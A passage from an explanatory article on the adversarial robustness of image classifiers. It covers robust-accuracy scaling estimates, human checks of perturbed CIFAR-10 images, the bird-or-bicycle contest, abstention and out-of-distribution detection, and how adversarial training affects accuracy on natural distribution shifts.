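where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The fitted formulas also showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%. The previous record holder in the study's comparison had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. The study's largest network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%, which is still the highest score in the ranking.

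They estimated that getting close to the 90% limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Their record network had used a little over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates across nine powers of ten, so it is a rough guide at best, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training method or network design.

### When people fail the test too

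A limit of 90% could reflect a weakness of the networks or a flaw in the test. AutoAttack had made the record network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions of these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people later classified the originals.

People were about 25% less accurate on the perturbed versions. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly. On that assumption, people's average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set was 90.46%, which implies that they recognised about 64% of the images that had misled the network. GPT-4 recognised 44%.

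Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of these, most judges made the same mistake as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed another animal or vehicle. The judges could not reliably identify anything in the rest. Removing all 727 raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

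The standard test marks some reasonable answers as errors, even at a bound of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues had already found the same fault on MNIST with much larger perturbations. This fault probably affects robust networks most, since Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations computed against such networks change what people see, while those computed against a standard network barely do.

The exact share is less certain, because only three researchers classified the images and they knew the purpose of the study. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the original versions, so some of the 727 images must have been hard to recognise even before the attack. The fault may also be rarer in large photographs than in CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide.

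Bartoldson and colleagues note that the human average matches the 90% limit predicted by their formulas. The match may be a coincidence, because the limit applies to networks under attacks aimed at them, while the people saw images designed to mislead a network. Nobody knows how people would do against perturbations aimed at them.

### Progress since 2024

Bunzel points out that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. By the spring of 2026, the CIFAR-10 record had stood for about two years. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. There may be no new entries because further progress requires too many resources, or because fewer people submit results.

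*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests used random noise, masks, altered objects, blurring and similar distortions, and changes of artistic style, none of which requires knowledge of the network's weights. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the rate of successful attacks by 3.2%, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more data. These results are weak evidence about white-box attacks, which can make a network fail completely even if it handles random noise well.

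### Stability is not correctness

All these defences aim to keep a network's answer the same when an image changes slightly. A network that answers "dog" for every image would meet this aim, so robust accuracy also requires the answer to be correct. It therefore counts errors on unperturbed images together with errors caused by the perturbation. Swin-L's robust accuracy is 62.3%, so it fails on 37.7% of the photographs under attack. It misclassifies 20.3% of the photographs before they are perturbed, so more than half of its failures under attack are errors on ordinary photographs, according to ImageNet's labels.

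A network that is stable within a norm bound may not be stable under larger changes either. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.4% for a standard network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of distortion, but fog lowers contrast across the whole picture, which changes the image far more than the training bound allows.

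The certified radius is the clearest example of the difference between stability and correctness, because its formula does not include the correct label. Suppose that a smoothed classifier mistakes the stingray in ImageNet-A for a volcano, as one network did, and that "volcano" wins 99% of the noisy copies at a σ of 0.5 while the runner-up wins 1%. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 1.16 can then change the classifier's answer, and this guarantee is as valid as it would be for a correct answer.

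## Defences when there is no perturbation to resist

Adversarial training, smoothing and purification try to keep the network's answer the same when somebody changes an image slightly. They have nothing to correct in an unaltered photograph of a stingray on a beach, or in a picture straight from a generator. For such images, a defender has to make the classifier more accurate or get it to abstain.

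### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in 2018 to test defences against images that need not be perturbations of existing ones. A defender submits a classifier that outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers receive its code and weights and may submit any image. A single image that every judge calls a bicycle and the classifier labels a bird breaks the defence. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* sets out the same rule. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

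Brown and colleagues chose these two classes because people can reliably tell whether an image clearly shows one of them, and because networks could already classify ordinary pictures of both perfectly. Any remaining failures would then be hard to blame on the difficulty of the task. They also wanted a problem that nobody could solve with hand-written rules, so that they would not have to define what counts as machine learning. They concede that a classifier without confident mistakes may be possible only for unambiguous tasks like this one.

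At least three people would judge each image, and doubt from any one of them was enough to reject it. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden. It also had to be real or a photorealistic rendering, so toys and drawings didn't qualify. These rules would have excluded much of what makes ImageNet-A difficult, such as tiny objects and a butterfly behind gauze.

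A classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the organisers required each entry to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, with every answer correct. Entries could abstain on any number of other images.

Even so, winning would have been very hard. Suppose a classifier gives a confident wrong answer on a share p of clear pictures. The chance that it gets through N such pictures without a mistake is

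(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A classifier that makes one mistake per million pictures has a 37% chance of classifying a million pictures without a mistake. For a 95% chance, it could make only about one mistake per 20 million. Each team could submit just ten images a day, but that hardly protects the defender, because attackers can run the classifier on their own computers and submit only the images it gets wrong. The photo site iNaturalist alone has millions of labelled animal pictures they could try. Any imperfect classifier has a confusing distribution in the weak sense, so to win the contest, a defender in effect needed a classifier whose mistakes were too rare for anybody to find.

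### The warm-up and what followed

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted entries to withstand three fixed attacks in a warm-up. One tried a grid of rotations and shifts. Another, SPSA, estimated the gradient by comparing the network's output probabilities for many slightly different copies of an image. The boundary attack used only the predicted class and moved along the border between "bird" and "bicycle" to look for a small perturbation. All three altered an existing photograph, so the warm-up did not test images made from scratch.

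Brown and colleagues' scoreboard lists accuracy at 80% coverage, meaning accuracy on the 80% of images that the network did not abstain on.

| Network | Ordinary pictures | Common distortions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Uesato, adversarial training (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhang and Li, TRADES (January 2019) | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
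| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on the contest's extra pictures | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

Abstaining on a fifth of the images barely helped the two undefended networks, which were confidently wrong about nearly all the perturbed ones. TRADES, the training method that rewards stable answers, did far better. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) shows boundary-attack images made against a network trained on this task with a version of TRADES. The network still classified them correctly, although the bicycles had obvious features of birds and the birds had features of bicycles. If an attacker had changed such images further, the judges might have stopped agreeing unanimously before the network was misled.

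A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of safety. To show this, Brown and colleagues built a deliberately useless defence that stopped both perturbation attacks. It added a little random noise to each image, which kept moving the border that the boundary attack follows. It also rounded the output probabilities to 0 or 1, which removed the differences that SPSA relies on. The boundary attack also supplied only 100 images, and a model with a 3% error rate could still classify all 100 correctly.

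According to a copy of their notice kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were verifying the entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato and preparing to launch the full contest. A listing updated in December 2025 shows that the repository of Brown and colleagues last changed on 17 September 2020, with no record of a launch. Apparently the open contest never ran and no defence faced 90 days of attack under its rules.

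### Abstaining when confidence is low

The simplest way to abstain is to set a threshold and give no answer when the highest class probability falls below it. Raising the threshold means fewer answers and usually fewer mistakes among them. The method depends on the network being less confident when it is wrong, but a network can be very confident in a wrong answer on photographs from ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 classified a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. A threshold high enough to reject that answer would also reject many correct ones.

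Abstaining is more useful when a network is better calibrated. When a well-calibrated network gives a probability of 80%, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) found that networks first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures were much better calibrated on ImageNet-A than a network trained only on ImageNet. But even a perfectly calibrated network is wrong on one in a hundred of the answers to which it gives a probability of 99%. An ordinary user would rarely meet those errors, but an attacker can search for the images that cause them and submit only those.

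Neither result comes from an attacker who knew about a threshold. Such an attacker would keep raising the wrong class's probability until it exceeded the threshold, as the searches for controversial stimuli already do. Wang and colleagues found unaltered Flickr photographs that networks misclassified with at least 80% confidence, so they did not need to compute such images.

### Detecting unusual inputs

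A classifier can also refuse images that differ from those it was trained to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with a second collection, ImageNet-O, which contains 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of those classes. They mixed these with ordinary photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and tested whether low confidence distinguished the ImageNet-O photographs from the rest.

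The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of flagged images that really are unusual, averaged over all thresholds. Random flagging scores 16.7%, because one image in six is unusual. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 18.0%. The best reported score is 24.8%, for the transformer DeiT-base. Training first on a collection of about 14 million images raised ResNet-50's score to 21.9%, but that collection overlaps with ImageNet-O, so part of the gain may come from having seen the same pictures.

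The selection was an attack on this particular detector, though the attacker could only choose photographs, not alter them. A detector that uses something other than the highest probability might do better on the same images.

This test also differs from the problem of confusing distributions. An ImageNet-O picture has no correct class, so abstaining is the only right response. A picture in a confusing distribution clearly shows class A, and a detector helps only if the picture also looks unusual. A detector might well flag a purple horse, but the photograph of the stingray on the beach is ordinary except for the combination of animal and place. A detector sensitive enough to reject it would also reject many pictures that the classifier gets right.

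### More data and collected failures

More training data has produced the largest gains on ImageNet-A, without reducing ordinary accuracy. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* reports that a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet got 10.2% of the photographs right, while the largest of the networks trained on Instagram pictures got 61.0%, still about 25 points below its accuracy on ImageNet.

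The gain from extra training data depends on the test photographs. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared networks of the same design with and without earlier training on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images. For ConvNeXt-L, the extra data raised accuracy from 84.3% to 86.6% on ImageNet and from 41.3% to 59.8% on ImageNet-A. On ObjectNet, whose photographers followed instructions and kept easy images, accuracy rose only from 27.1% to 30.6%. The gain may be larger on ImageNet-A because it collects images that networks trained on ImageNet got wrong, and a network with different training should avoid some of those errors. The ObjectNet result may be a better guide to how much extra data helps with unfamiliar views and settings.

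Both sets of photographs date from 2019, so no attacker adapted to these larger networks. Jia and colleagues used a more active attack in their audit of vision-language models, generating pictures of ten kinds of animal from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". For each animal, a genetic algorithm started with 20 prompts and recombined them over eight generations, favouring those whose pictures most often misled a classifier. The final prompts misled the classifier more than 84% of the time. CLIP classified 38.25% of the resulting pictures correctly.

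Nobody perturbed these pictures, and anyone can generate more from the prompts, which are short descriptions. They therefore come closer than ImageNet-A to the stronger version of a confusing distribution. However, the success rate counts any wrong answer as a success. The search also used CLIP's similarity score to check whether a picture still matched its animal, and that score is a poor substitute for human judges.

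A defender could also collect a network's failures and train on them. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with ImageNet-A and found no clear improvement. The correct class was among the network's five most probable answers for fewer than 5% of the held-out pictures. The bird-or-bicycle contest would have encouraged the same approach on a larger scale, because Brown and colleagues planned to publish the attacks every week and require each new defence to withstand all earlier attacks. Training on past attacks might satisfy that rule without stopping the next attack. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' retrained network handled random rotations and shifts better, but it was almost as easy to mislead as before when they searched for the worst ones.

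### Adversarially trained networks on unaltered photographs

Most of the evidence suggests that adversarial training does not help where there is no perturbation, even though it might discourage a network from using faint patterns. The table compares standard training with adversarial training at an ε of 4/255, using figures from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. "Repainted" refers to ImageNet pictures whose surface textures a program has replaced.

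| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.3% → 70.4% | 5.1% → 3.7% | 19.1% → 11.8% | 9.1% → 15.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% → 72.4% | 6.4% → 5.4% | 20.0% → 13.0% | 10.3% → 16.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 81.5% → 70.1% | 16.3% → 3.4% | 22.9% → 11.0% | 12.0% → 13.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% → 76.1% | 31.3% → 10.5% | 25.3% → 15.8% | 21.8% → 22.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% → 78.1% | 41.3% → 14.1% | 27.1% → 17.7% | 23.9% → 25.2% |

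ResNet-50 is an apparent exception. Its ImageNet-A accuracy rose from 0.1% to 2.6%, but the dataset's filter had already forced the standard network's score close to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues used a fairer baseline, a newly trained ResNet-50, which scored 2.17%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, which means it classified about 37 fewer of the 7,500 photographs correctly.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, which may explain part of these results. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L and the standard ResNet-152 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet. The ConvNeXt-L does better on ImageNet-A (14.1% against 6.4%) but worse on ObjectNet (17.7% against 20.0%). The two networks have different designs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

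Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) made a more careful comparison in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets and divided each network's accuracy on altered or unfamiliar pictures by its accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio was roughly the same for every network on pictures with blur, noise and similar distortions, but it was lower for the adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet. Their lower accuracy on ImageNet therefore does not explain the whole drop on ObjectNet.

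### Why resisting perturbations can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues explain the result with a linear model that predicts a number y from "core" features, which belong to the object, and "spurious" ones, which merely tend to accompany it. They prove that the average squared error under attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ is the typical size of the error without an attack, θ is the list of weights, c₁ is √(2/π) and c₂ is 1 − c₁². The attacker's contribution is ε‖θ‖_q, so reducing the norm of the weights reduces it. For an attack limited by the ℓ2 norm, q is 2 and ‖θ‖_q is the ordinary length of θ.

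Suppose one feature of the object is +1 for a stingray and −1 for a volcano, and three features of the background always take the same value as the object feature. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the object feature and 0 on the others outputs +1 for a stingray, and its weights have a length of 1. A model that puts a weight of 1/4 on each of the four features gives the same output, but its weights have a length of 1/2, so the attacker can move its output only half as far. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model.

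If someone photographs the stingray on land, all three background features become −1. The first model still outputs +1, but the second outputs 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, so it classifies the unperturbed image as "volcano".

Under the max norm, q is 1, so ‖θ‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models. Spreading the weight then helps only if the background features vary over a wider range than the object feature, because features with a wider range need smaller weights to have the same effect.

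The experiments broadly agree. Moayeri and colleagues tested networks on pictures with swapped backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background was random rather than from the same class. It fell more than for standard networks in nine of the ten networks trained under ℓ2, but in only five of the ten trained under the max norm. One ResNet-50 trained under a large ℓ2 bound lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. In a similar test with land birds pasted onto water and water birds onto land, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten max-norm networks relied more on the background than standard networks did.

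These tests changed only the background. ObjectNet also changes the object's orientation and the viewpoint, so backgrounds may not explain all of the drop there. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes a case where the effect reverses. Perturbations under the max norm can make a model rely less on misleading features when those features correlate with the label in the training data but do not dominate the data.

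How training uses the perturbed images also matters. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) reported that adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by about 15%, and aimed instead to raise that accuracy with perturbed images. An EfficientNet-B7 trained partly on perturbed images scored about 7 points higher on ImageNet-A than one trained without them.

None of these photographs came from an attacker who had adapted to the network. When an attacker does adapt and ignores the perturbation bound, adversarial training can fail completely. In the contest's small trial with two handwritten digits, Brown and colleagues report that an adversarially trained network scored 100% on ordinary digits and 0% on rotated and shifted ones, even after it had abstained on a fifth of them.

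### Training towards shape

For every network in the table, adversarial training lowered accuracy on real photographs but raised it on repainted ones, which suggests that the training made the networks depend less on texture. Training directly on repainted pictures is meant to have the same effect. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 0.13 percentage points, or about ten photographs.

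Training on repainted pictures can also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists a ResNet-50 trained this way with an ImageNet accuracy of 60.2%, compared with about 76% for standard training. The paper also measures "effective robustness", the difference between a network's accuracy on a new test set and the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs chosen to match the original ones, the network's effective robustness was 1.4 points, far less than the roughly 16 points it had lost on ImageNet.

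Backgrounds may cause more of the errors on these photographs than textures do, as the cropping experiments suggested, and this would help explain both results. Shape training might help more with objects that have misleading textures, such as a sofa covered in leopard print, but neither test set concentrates on them, and no attacker chose pictures with this defence in mind.

### Perceptual distance and generative classifiers

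Pixel norms treat a slight rotation as a large change. A perceptual distance compares two images by the features that a network computes from them:

d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖

where φ(x) is a list of the network's internal values for x. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed defences based on such a distance in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), with the aim of resisting kinds of attack that the training had not included. A bound on d can cover changes of colour or position that a useful pixel bound leaves out. It still measures the distance from a starting image, though, so it promises nothing about a new photograph. The distance also depends on a network with errors of its own, and an attacker can look for a change that people find obvious and φ barely registers. Tramèr and colleagues' argument applies here as well, since a distance that always matched human classes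 would already have solved the classification problem.

A generative classifier needs no starting image. It learns a separate probability p(x | y) for the images of each class y, and picks the class with the highest value of

p(x | y)·p(y)

where p(y) is how common the class is. If p(x | y) is low for every class, the classifier can abstain. A standard classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 even for an image that fits none of its classes, whereas these values can all be small together.

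The best evidence for this approach comes from Golan and colleagues' controversial digits, on which the generative network matched people's judgements more closely than the other networks did. The search had full access to the generative network while making these images, so it could adapt to this defence, though each image also had to produce the intended response from the other network in the pair. However, the generative network was a poorer match with people on ordinary digits. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images, a partly generative network did barely better than one with adversarial training.
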